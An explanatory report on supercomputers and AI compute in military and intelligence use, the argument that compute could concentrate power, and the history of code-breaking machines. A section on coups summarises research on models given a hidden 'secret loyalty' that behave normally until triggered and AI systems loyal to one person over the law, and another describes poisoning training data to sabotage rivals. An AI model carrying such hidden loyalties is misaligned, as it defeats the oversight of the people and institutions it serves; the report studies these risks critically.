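# Supercomputers in war and espionage, and the risk that they concentrate power

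## What is a supercomputer, and why do armies and spy agencies want one?

A supercomputer is a set of many processors linked to work on one problem, far larger than the ordinary machines of its time. Since the 1940s, governments have used the largest computers available to break codes, design weapons and search intercepted messages, and they now use AI data centres for the same purposes. For decades they were also the main buyers. Around 2003, the National Academies' *The Role of Government in Supercomputing* stated that public money had directly or indirectly paid for most supercomputers in the United States, Japan and elsewhere, and that its committee had no evidence this would change. But companies now own most of the largest machines. Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation a person, company or state can carry out in a given time. Some writers warn that whoever holds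 most of it could gain a lasting military lead, watch whole populations and run covert operations that nobody can check.

### How the machines work

Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers, shows how processors share a problem. It solves simultaneous equations like the ones schoolchildren solve, but with thousands or millions of unknowns instead of two. The numbers in the equations form a huge square table, which the software cuts into blocks, usually between 32 and 256 numbers on a side, and deals out among the processors. Each processor works on its own blocks, sends the others any results they need, and waits for the results it needs from them. Small blocks spread the work evenly, but very small ones mean more messages and more time spent fetching data, according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. On a cheap network where every message goes down one wire, adding processors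 soon stops helping much. So a supercomputer needs good links between its processors as well as a large number of them.

Some jobs hardly need the links between processors. To guess a secret key, each processor can try its own range of keys without exchanging data with the others until one finds the right key. A weather forecast relies heavily on the links. The air in each square of the map pushes on the air in the next, so the processors must keep exchanging results.

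Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation (some digits and an exponent), and an operation is one addition or one multiplication. The Linpack test requires 64-bit numbers, which hold roughly 16 decimal digits. The fastest machine on the public rankings is LineShine, in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. It has about 13.8 million cores, the units that do the arithmetic, each ticking 1.55 billion times a second. Its theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is a billion billion operations per second), or 128 operations per core per tick. On Linpack it reached 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 percent of that peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Linpack shows any machine at its best, since TOP500 acknowledges that no other realistic program gets closer to the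 peak.

AI data centres do a different kind of arithmetic. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training sets these numbers by running examples through the model, measuring the error in the output, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Thousands of chips each process a share of the examples and then combine their corrections, so training works best on chips with fast links between them. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or label a photograph. One request may need only a few chips, and inference can be spread across many buildings.

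The finished model is a file that can be copied. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so a state can use one without having owned the machine that trained it. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, usually keep the files and sell access.

Neither training nor inference needs 16-digit precision. AI programs can use 16-bit numbers, often 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones, and chip designers have added special circuits for this less precise arithmetic. Analysts therefore count AI chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and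 networking, so two sites with the same score may not be equally good for training. By this count, the largest AI data centre in late November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates held the equivalent of about 1,475,000 H100s. Epoch AI calculates that the top figure has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

### What states do with them

States give large computers three jobs: simulating things, running AI models and searching.

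One use of supercomputers is simulation. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them in 1992, so the government paid for a series of supercomputers to model how its warheads were ageing. Several of these ranked among the world's fastest in June 2000, when Route Fifty's *U.S. government owns seven of the 10 fastest computers* (2000) described the programme. Some simulations have to finish in time for a battle. The National Academies committee noted that in the 1991 Gulf War, American forces calculated which parts of enemy territory were hidden from enemy radar, a result that is of little use once the aircraft have left.

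Running AI models is the newest of the three. In 2017 the US Defense Department set up Project Maven to run image-recognition models on drone video. The department had far more of this video than its analysts could watch.

Spy agencies do most of the searching, especially those that do signals intelligence, which means gathering intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Three of them matter most in this report. The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department since 1952, intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the American government. Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) does both jobs for the United Kingdom and descends from the country's code-breaking organisation of the Second World War. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit.

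A spy agency has to search both the messages and call records it has already collected and the possible keys to messages it cannot read. An analyst may want to find, for example, every call made to or from a certain phone number last year. The NSA has its own building for cryptanalysis, the search for keys, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Oak Ridge Today, 318 scientists, engineers and other staff work there on code-breaking with fast computers and on other classified projects.

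Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the older kind, the sender and receiver use the same key to lock and unlock the message, so they need a way to share it without anyone else seeing it. Public-key encryption, which researchers first published in the 1970s, avoids this problem. Each person has a pair of related keys, gives one out freely and keeps the other private. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can open it. This depends on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product may be beyond any existing machine. A typical web connection uses a public-key method to agree on a new shared key, then encrypts the traffic with the shared key because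 that is much faster.

Key length is the number of bits, ones and zeros, in a key. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible shared keys, so adding a few bits can offset a much more powerful computer. The lengths of shared and public keys can't be compared directly, because attackers use mathematical shortcuts against public keys instead of trying every possible private key. Many public keys are therefore 2,048 bits or longer, while a shared key is safe with 128.

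### What the public rankings miss

The TOP500, the best-known record of large computers, has listed the 500 fastest every June and November since 1993. The November 2026 edition includes 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). These counts don't measure the balance of computing power between the two countries, or between governments and companies.

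The list is a poor guide to AI computing power partly because it ranks machines on Linpack, a test of 64-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Microsoft's Eagle with Japan's Fugaku. The two are close on Linpack, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in 8-bit arithmetic because it has AI chips and Fugaku does not. LineShine has no AI chips either. It beat El Capitan, the American weapons-laboratory machine, on Linpack, but ran at less than half El Capitan's speed on a mixed-precision test. When LineShine first appeared, experts told Reuters that its result may show more about Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency than about its place in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). Eagle ranked seventh on the list in June 2026 with the computing power of around 15,000 H100 chips, while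 Colossus 2, which has about a hundred times as much, is not in the top ten.

The other problem is that entry is voluntary. "I can't force them," Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, told New Scientist in 2022, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Are the World's Most Powerful Supercomputers Operating In Secret?* A cloud company has little reason to enter. Pilz and colleagues point out that the test ties up a machine that could be earning money, and that the result would tell competitors something about the company's plans. Chinese owners largely stopped submitting in the early 2020s, presumably to avoid attention and American sanctions. Dongarra told Holly Chik, for *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, that he still knew the missing machines existed, because scientists had published papers about using them. LineShine itself had not appeared on any list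 before it ranked first. A missing machine is not necessarily secret, though, because some owners just dislike the exercise. The supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois is one of them and boycotts the list, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

Spy agencies have the strongest reasons to keep their machines off the TOP500 list. The entries under TOP500's *National Security Agency* begin in June 1993 with a machine in fourth place and end in June 1998 with one in 491st. The agency's best entry in June 1996 ranked 34th, but TOP500's *National Security Agency, Fort Meade, Maryland* (1996), written that May, said the NSA was definitely a top-ten site. The list's compilers had seen published test results from a 1,024-processor Cray T3D, the largest of its type, which had then gone to an unnamed "classified"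 site. They believed the site was the NSA's and warned that their count of its machines might be wrong. Four years later, two of the ten fastest computers on the list were classified government machines with no agency named. Simon McIntosh-Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, said in the 2022 article that some American security agencies have machines that would rank at the very top, which may well be true, though he gave no measurements.

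The rules of TOP500 (2026) exclude any system that cannot solve a range of scientific problems, so a computer built only for code-breaking could not enter the list even if its owner wanted to. FLOP/s would also be a poor measure of such a machine, because trying keys mostly involves shuffling and comparing bits and takes little floating-point arithmetic.

### How outsiders know about secret computing

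Because the rankings are so incomplete, most knowledge of secret computing comes from five other kinds of evidence. Declassified histories are the most reliable, followed by leaked documents, records of budgets and purchases, companies' statements, and anonymous officials. This order is rough. For example, a purchase record is better evidence of a building's size than a leaked slide is.

Declassified histories are written by people with access to the agency's own files, so they can show whether a machine worked, what it cost and what went wrong, which almost no other source can. But they are released decades later. Britain kept its wartime Colossus code-breaking computers secret until the 1970s (the Memphis data centre of the same name is unrelated). Censors also cut passages, and because the agency chooses which histories to release, embarrassing ones may take longer to come out.

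Leaked documents are more recent. Some of the files that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013 were only months old. Their writers did not expect the public to read them, so they had no reason to mislead it, but they did have bosses to impress and budgets to defend. A leaked slide is therefore strong evidence that a programme existed and of what its managers wanted from it, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Leakers also take only some of the files, and outsiders cannot tell what was in the others.

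Budgets and purchases show size and timing. An industry analyst told the National Academies committee in 2003 that the US government spent 700 to 800 million dollars a year on high-end computing, in an American market of about a billion. That sum included classified programmes, but it doesn't show how much went to code-breaking and how much to weapon design. Construction also gives evidence of size. Epoch AI's staff estimate the power of data centres from satellite images, building permits and rooftop cooling equipment. Their figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true one about 80 percent of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so a site they put at 1,000 megawatts could easily be 750 or 1,350. In September 2026 their tracker covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.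 Images of a building's roof cannot show what the chips inside are used for, such as training a chatbot or sorting intercepted phone calls.

Companies know what they have built and sold, and they risk penalties if they lie to investors about it. Their blog posts are less reliable. Pilz and colleagues found that companies advertise their machines but are vague about how many they have and how large the biggest are. Even an honest company may not know how its software is used in military and intelligence work, because a customer running it on a classified network may not tell the supplier.

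Anonymous officials are sometimes the only source. The account in Oak Ridge Today of the NSA's building is typical in combining such sources with details that can be checked. A reporter could check the cost (41 million dollars), floor area (214,000 square feet) and year of completion (2006) against contracts or the building itself. For what goes on inside, the account relies on former insiders, one of them an unnamed "ex-NSA computer expert", and it cites three sources for the programme as a whole. These people may be telling the truth, but they may also be out of date, hold a grudge or have an old project to promote, and readers can't tell which without knowing who they are.

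## How does the argument run from computing power to concentrated power?

The fear that computing power could let a few people dominate everyone else rests on four premises:

1. Usefulness: computing power is useful for war and spying.
2. Concentration: few hold it.
3. Duration: their lead lasts long enough for them to use it.
4. Weak restraint: little restrains them.

If all four are true, the conclusion is that the holders could gain power over everyone else and perhaps keep it.

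The premises have to be true of the same people at the same time. A company with a million chips and no army doesn't threaten a neighbouring country unless a government can take over its machines or rent them. An army with a powerful computer gains little if its rival has one just as good six months later. "Useful" is also a broad word that covers tasks such as scheduling a navy's repairs, which wouldn't give a country enough power to conquer a continent.

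People who make this argument fear three different outcomes, and each outcome needs the premises in a different strength.

| Feared outcome | Usefulness | Concentration | Duration | Weak restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state dominates other states | Enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival | One state is far ahead of the world | Long enough to build and deploy new weapons | Rivals cannot stop the project, or dare not |
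| A government dominates its citizens | Enough to watch and police a population | The government has far more than its citizens | No lead over foreign states needed | Courts, legislators and officials cannot stop it |
| A small group seizes a state | Enough to defeat or bypass the army | A few people control the best systems in the country | As long as the seizure takes | Nobody inside the company or government checks them |

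Evidence against one outcome therefore may not count against another. If American and Chinese AI stay about equally capable for decades, neither country is likely to rule the other through AI, but either government could still use its AI against its own people.

### The Cold War version

A simpler form of the argument is much older than today's AI. In the 1980s the US Defense Department warned that the Soviet Union was buying and stealing Western computers and microelectronics that would help its forces catch up with America's. John Arquilla, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, returned to the theme after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the Clinton administration had just loosened limits on selling supercomputers abroad. In *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (1996), he called high-performance computing "an essential element of national power in the information age".

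Arquilla did not think the sales would create many new nuclear powers. He cited a 1990 study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which found that America had designed its 1960s arsenal with no more computing power than a hand calculator had by 1990. But Russia and China already had warheads, and better computers might let them improve those warheads in simulation, without the underground tests that other countries could detect. He worried more about conventional war, because supercomputers would let rivals build the communications and battle-management systems that gave American forces their edge, along with better armour and submarine detection.

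Arquilla also saw why a lead might not last. The best Russian and Chinese machines of the time ran at about 1.5 billion operations a second. India, which the United States had tried much harder to shut out, had built its own machine that reached about three billion. Arquilla compared this with the 1800s, when British controls on steam engines raised France's costs by over 35 percent and France built an engine industry anyway. Controls can protect a lead for some years and then shorten it, because they give the rival a reason to make its own. China's LineShine is now more than a billion times as fast as the Chinese machines Arquilla described. That American lead did not last, although it may still have been worth having at the time.

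In Arquilla's version of the argument, computers help engineers design weapons and help officers command troops. Newer versions start from the possibility that computers might replace the engineers, officers and troops.

### Replacing the people a ruler depends on

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these supporters can desert or overthrow him. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Officials can also resist less openly by working slowly, losing files or talking to reporters.

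AI could remove this check if software learns to do the work of analysts and officials, and robots and drones learn to do the work of police and soldiers. A ruler who owned the machines would no longer have to persuade or pay people to do these jobs, so their refusal would not matter. The machines might also stay obedient for longer than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly obedient model and keep replacing its AI workers with fresh copies, so that no generation of officials grows up with different ideas.

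Each copy of an AI model needs chips to run. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a large collection of AI agents would rival a skilled workforce, and that a country's power would then depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. Historically, wealth and population limited a country's power. If they are right, a small country with many chips could have the equivalent of a large population of analysts.

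Some evidence suggests that the first step has begun. Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project, has grown into a system for choosing targets. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes a test in which 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team that did this work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is 99 percent fewer people who might object to a target or leak a target list. But this was only a test, it covered only target selection, and the 20 people could still refuse.

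A ruler with an automated army would also depend on new people to train the models, repair the robots, supply the chips and keep the electricity on. Machines cannot lose their nerve, but automated forces have another weakness that human ones lack. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful cyberattack could give the attacker control of them, so an enemy might capture an entire army at once.

### One state over the others

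The international version of the argument takes its terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom argued that the chance of such a lead depends on how fast AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would probably have no competitor at the same stage, but if this took decades, several projects would probably get there together. He also asked whether the holder would use the advantage, since the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to take over the world.

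Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned this into a forecast with dates and a policy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). His military argument, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that once AI can do research, a country could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of normal technological progress. Aschenbrenner thinks the 1991 Gulf War shows how much such a lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks.

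The comparison is good evidence that better technology can beat equal numbers. It is weaker evidence about superpowers, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and missile defences would stop whatever was left. None of this is known to be possible. The coalition had also built its aircraft and tanks before the war, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would at first have only designs. He expects robot factories to turn these into weapons quickly, and suggests that a lead of months might be enough if AI could paralyse an enemy's forces by hacking them. He admits that unknown limits and frictions could slow everything down.

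Aschenbrenner had a financial stake in fast AI progress. He launched an AI investment fund alongside his essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. That doesn't make him wrong, and some of his forecasts did well. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* revisits them and finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. The military argument holds only if both kinds come true, since it depends on how quickly machines improve and how rival governments respond.

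#### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree that AI might give a state an enormous advantage, but they don't think a rival would let any state gain it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state coerce others without making their nuclear weapons useless, for example with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would make the nuclear weapons useless as well. The fastest way to reach it is for AI to do AI research. They imagine one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up the whole field only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

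A rival would have two reasons to stop such a project. If it succeeded, the rival would be at the owner's mercy, and if the owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore expect rivals to sabotage these projects, and they think the threat of sabotage will deter states from starting them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

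The saboteur would start quietly and escalate only if it had to. Its spies would first find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers would then damage it in secret, for instance by corrupting the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so this kind of attack would be hard to spot. If secrecy failed, the saboteur would openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power station. It would then move to missiles, and after that to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and the saboteur could disrupt the construction. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a site that is only running chatbots.

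The plan has serious problems. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), sabotage could slow AI progress but is unlikely to halt it permanently, and it risks military escalation. If companies got much better at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. Once training ends, the owner can copy the model to many sites, so a saboteur would do best to strike before then, when it is hardest to know whether the project is dangerous. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, waiting for proof would also be risky.

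*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) mentions Iran's use of drones against data centres, which shows that a state will attack them. But deterrence by sabotage depends on a believable threat that one nuclear power would risk war with another to interrupt a training run, and Iran's attacks do not show that a nuclear power would take that risk.

### A government over its citizens

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known recent case about repression at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, so they can be only as cruel as those people are willing to be. He expects AI to remove that limit.

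Amodei worries about four tools. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen around. AI surveillance could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so openly. Personalised propaganda could influence someone for years. An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to use the other three. These are not equally likely. Surveillance mostly requires reading and sorting text, which AI models already do. The claim about propaganda is much more speculative, since Amodei extrapolates from a few present-day cases of people under a chatbot's influence to the brainwashing of most of a population.

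This version of the argument doesn't require a lead over the rest of the world. A government years behind the leading AI companies could still watch its own people if its models were good enough and the people couldn't stop it. The most important premise is therefore that restraints on the government are weak. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the threats, but he also worries that democratic governments could turn such weapons on their own citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his rule that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies.

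In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests enforcing such a rule by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons, or by training the weapons to obey lawful authority. He would also ban their use inside the United States. The essay applies the argument to rivalry between countries as well. He imagines a country with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, which could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacturing and so on. A country three years behind might then be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

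Amodei sells the technology he is warning about, and he favours export controls that would hold back his Chinese competitors. But he also asks for mandatory testing and for a government power to block the release of dangerous models, which would bind his own company. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* makes a sharper criticism, that he treats the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him are choosing to run it. If companies can choose to slow the race, doing so is a possible restraint on the concentration of power.

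### A small group over a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI might help a handful of people take over a country. A head of state or a company's chief could staff an institution with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it behaves normally until the right moment. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is very good at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it before anyone else caught up.

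MacAskill and Moorhouse name other groups that could use an automated army to take or keep power. Foreign enemies could hack into it, employees of the company that built it could leave themselves a way in, and politicians in office could use it to stay there. They also think a company at the technological frontier might build an army from scratch, if factories could expand fast enough. Companies have taken on the role of states before, and Amodei gives the East India Company as an example.

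Building a secret loyalty into an AI model takes access more than computing power. An engineer in the right job might manage it even if the owner of the world's largest data centre might not. Concentration still increases the harm, because if one company's model runs the army, the police and the tax office, a single hidden instruction affects all three. But the restraints that matter are ordinary internal controls, such as rules on who can change a model and who checks the change.

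Power could also concentrate more slowly, through wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy model to show how a small lead could become a huge one. Suppose two economies follow the same growth curve, but one is a single unit of time ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, an economy's size at time t is e^t, and the leader is always e times as large as the follower, or about 2.7 times. Now suppose growth keeps speeding up, so that size is e^(t²). The leader is then e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. The gap widens only because the leader reaches each faster stage of growth first.

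The arithmetic is right, but the model assumes that growth can speed up without limit and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Trade, spying and copying would all let the follower skip ahead. In practice, whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on how easily the leader's methods spread.

### Objections and replies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known opponents of this way of thinking. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing a technology from getting organisations to use it, which requires testing, training and new ways of working. In slides for a talk about the essay, Narayanan says the big effects will unfold "over decades".

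If so, the international version of the argument is doubtful, because a lead in computing power would disappear before an army could benefit from it. An army that needs 15 years to absorb a new kind of AI gains little from a laboratory that is one year ahead, since its rival will have the same AI long before either army has learned to use it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejecting the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest why slow habits might not last. If most countries delayed new factories with permits and one country didn't, that country would soon have most of the world's industry. War creates the same pressure faster. Späth describes how the Ukrainian army captured an enemy position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, about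 four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Armies fighting for survival can therefore change faster than Narayanan's timescale of decades. An army at peace may still change slowly, and capturing one position is far less than replacing infantry.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control, according to Aalborg University's summary for its students. Amodei replies that lawmakers did not foresee the technology when they wrote the existing laws. For instance, American agencies are allowed to buy personal data from companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI could infer the most private details of everyone's life from it. This seems a good reason to change particular laws, but it doesn't show that courts and parliaments will fail to change them.

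Concentration would still be a worry even if AI were a normal technology. Thompson notes that on Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, normal technologies often produce winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies. Some of the proposed remedies could add to the problem. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". One such measure would be to let only a few trusted companies build advanced AI, which would deliberately concentrate control over it.

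Another objection comes from Späth, a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, who sees two contests rather than a single race for one country to win. The United States and China are competing for first place, while everyone else needs only AI that is good enough for their purposes. They can get it without building frontier models, because open-weight models have kept catching up with the best ones within months. He calls this the "rubber-band dynamic" and thinks it will last only if companies fail to stop others from copying their models.

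This weakens the argument that one state would dominate all the others. A medium-sized country with good open-weight models would be harder to bully than Aschenbrenner suggests. But Späth agrees with him that being first matters for the two leading states. Open-weight models also make repression at home easier, since a government can use them to watch its citizens without anyone's permission. And a country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. If power comes from running millions of copies, a state with few chips remains weak even when its model is as good as anyone's.

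Some critics go further and doubt that a shortage of chips is much of a handicap. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution argued in 2025 that American controls were teaching Chinese companies to use computing power very efficiently, which would make them stronger once they had good chips of their own. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, replies that if having less computing power were an advantage, countries would tax imported AI chips and companies would sell theirs off, but both are buying as many as they can. Companies that find a more efficient method also tend to use the computing power they save to build larger models and serve more users. This shows that buyers value computing power, but it is weaker evidence about armies, because chips that are profitable for running chatbots may not give a military advantage.

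Much of the writing on the subject has that gap. Clancy and Naugle, for example, measure a country's AI power mainly by its total computing capacity, along with its number of frontier models. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and leave the debate over it to others. Using such a measure as evidence that computing power brings national power would be circular.

### Evidence for and against each premise

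The claim that computing power is useful in war and espionage would look stronger if the side with more of it had won something that a similar opponent without it could not have won. The best evidence would come from both sides' records, since the winner may credit its computers with a success that came from spies or luck. The claim would look weaker if big machines had failed to read an important cipher or had missed signs of an attack in messages already collected, or if the side with far fewer chips had fought about as well as its opponent in a long war. The best test of whether machines can replace people is how many staff a task needs in real operations.

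How concentrated power is depends on who can decide what the machines do. Chip sales and satellite pictures show who owns them, but not who controls them, because a government might be able to commandeer a company's data centres, or the company might be able to refuse. The argument would be weaker if ordinary hardware and open-weight models could do military and intelligence work nearly as well as the largest data centres.

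The argument assumes that a lead in computing lasts long enough to be used. A lead helps in a war only if rivals take longer to match a new capability than its owner takes to get it working in the field. A nine-month lead is useless for a weapon that takes five years to build, but it could be plenty for a hacking tool that works the day it is finished. Successful sabotage of the leader would weaken this assumption, and so would export controls that pushed a rival into making its own chips.

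Past attempts to stop or limit programmes help test the premise that restraints are weak. Evidence against it includes cases where courts stopped a programme, legislators cut its budget or employees' refusal made a difference. Evidence for it includes programmes that continued under another name after a ban, and abuses that overseers learned about only from a leak. A lack of known abuses proves little either way, because outsiders may be unable to tell effective oversight from successful secrecy.

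## What did code-breaking computers achieve from the 1940s to the 1990s?

Code-breaking is the best-documented test of whether computing power helps in war and espionage. Britain and the United States have released detailed histories of their early code-breaking machines, including several machines that failed. The machines did their best-known work against German ciphers. The United States then spent far more attacking Soviet ciphers, with much less success.

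### How the bombes attacked Enigma

The German armed forces protected most of their radio messages with Enigma, a cipher machine about the size of a typewriter. When the operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wired wheels and back again, and lit up the letter to send. The wheels turned as the operator typed, so the scrambling changed with every letter.

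In the German army's version of the Enigma machine, the operator chose three wheels from a set of five and put them in order, which he could do in 60 ways. Each arrangement had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and the ten plugboard cables could pair up the letters in about 150 trillion ways. That makes about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, and the Germans changed the setting daily. A machine testing a million settings a second would have needed five million years to try them all.

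Before the war, Polish mathematicians worked out how Enigma scrambled messages, according to Invention & Technology's *The Code War*. They had help from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, a German official who sold manuals and key lists to French intelligence. Alan Turing then found a way to narrow the search for Enigma's settings if someone could guess part of a message. The code-breakers often could, because German units sent weather reports and other routine messages in the same words day after day. Enigma never turned a letter into itself, so the code-breakers could slide their guess along the coded text and rule out any position where a letter lined up with the same letter.

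Turing's machine, the bombe, looked for wheel positions consistent with the guess. Suppose the guess implied that E had become T at one point in the message, T had become R at another, and R had become E at a third. Nobody knew which letter the plugboard had swapped with E, so the bombe tried one, say K. Given that assumption, the known wiring of the wheels determined the swap for T, then for R, and then for E again. If the swap for E came out as anything but K, the assumption was false. If all 26 letters failed, the wheel position was wrong and the bombe moved to the next one.

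A false assumption survives one such loop by chance about once in 26 times, so a single loop proves little. With three loops, only about one wrong wheel position in 676 survives, which leaves about 26 false alarms per wheel order for people to check by hand.

Because of Turing's logic, the bombe did not have to search through the plugboard settings. It had to test only about a million possibilities (60 wheel orders times 17,576 positions) instead of 1.6 × 10^20. One bombe took roughly a quarter of an hour per wheel order, so five could test all 60 in about three hours. Britain and the United States built several hundred bombes.

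Even so, a small German change could shut the code-breakers out. In February 1942 the U-boats began using a fourth wheel, which multiplied the number of possible positions by 26, and Britain could read almost none of their messages for ten months. That ended after British sailors took a codebook for short weather reports from a sinking submarine, U-559, which gave the code-breakers new guesses to test. Faster American bombes then did much of the work. They were reliable enough to use, whereas Vannevar Bush of MIT, who was designing other devices for the navy, had led a project with a string of failures. Johnson (1995), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal NSA history, nevertheless calls the American bombe a "technological dinosaur" beside Bush's designs.

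### How Colossus attacked the Lorenz cipher

The German high command sent its most important messages by teleprinter, encrypted with a cipher machine made by the Lorenz company. A teleprinter turns each character into five bits. The Lorenz machine added two streams of bits to these, one from five wheels that moved at every character and one from five wheels that sometimes stood still. Two more wheels controlled when the second set moved. Adding two bits here gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so the receiver could recover the message by adding the same streams again.

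The British worked out this design without seeing a machine, thanks to one operator's mistake. On 30 August 1941 he sent a message of about 4,000 characters, and the receiving station asked him to repeat it. He broke the rules by reusing the same machine setting, and he retyped the message with small changes, such as abbreviations. Adding the two coded texts together cancelled the machine's streams. John Tiltman, a veteran code-breaker, worked out both messages from what remained, which also gave him the machine's output. Over the next few months the mathematician Bill Tutte deduced from this output how many wheels the machine had and how each one moved.

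Tutte also found a statistical test for the wheels' starting positions. It used the first two of each character's five bits, which agreed if both had changed since the previous character or both had stayed the same. German text often repeats letters and the second group of wheels often paused, so the two bits agreed slightly more often than they would by chance, but the steadily moving wheels hid this pattern. A code-breaker who knew the arrangement of pins on the first two of these wheels could guess their starting positions, remove their effect and count the agreements. The bits agreed about 55 percent of the time for the right guess and about 50 percent for a wrong one.

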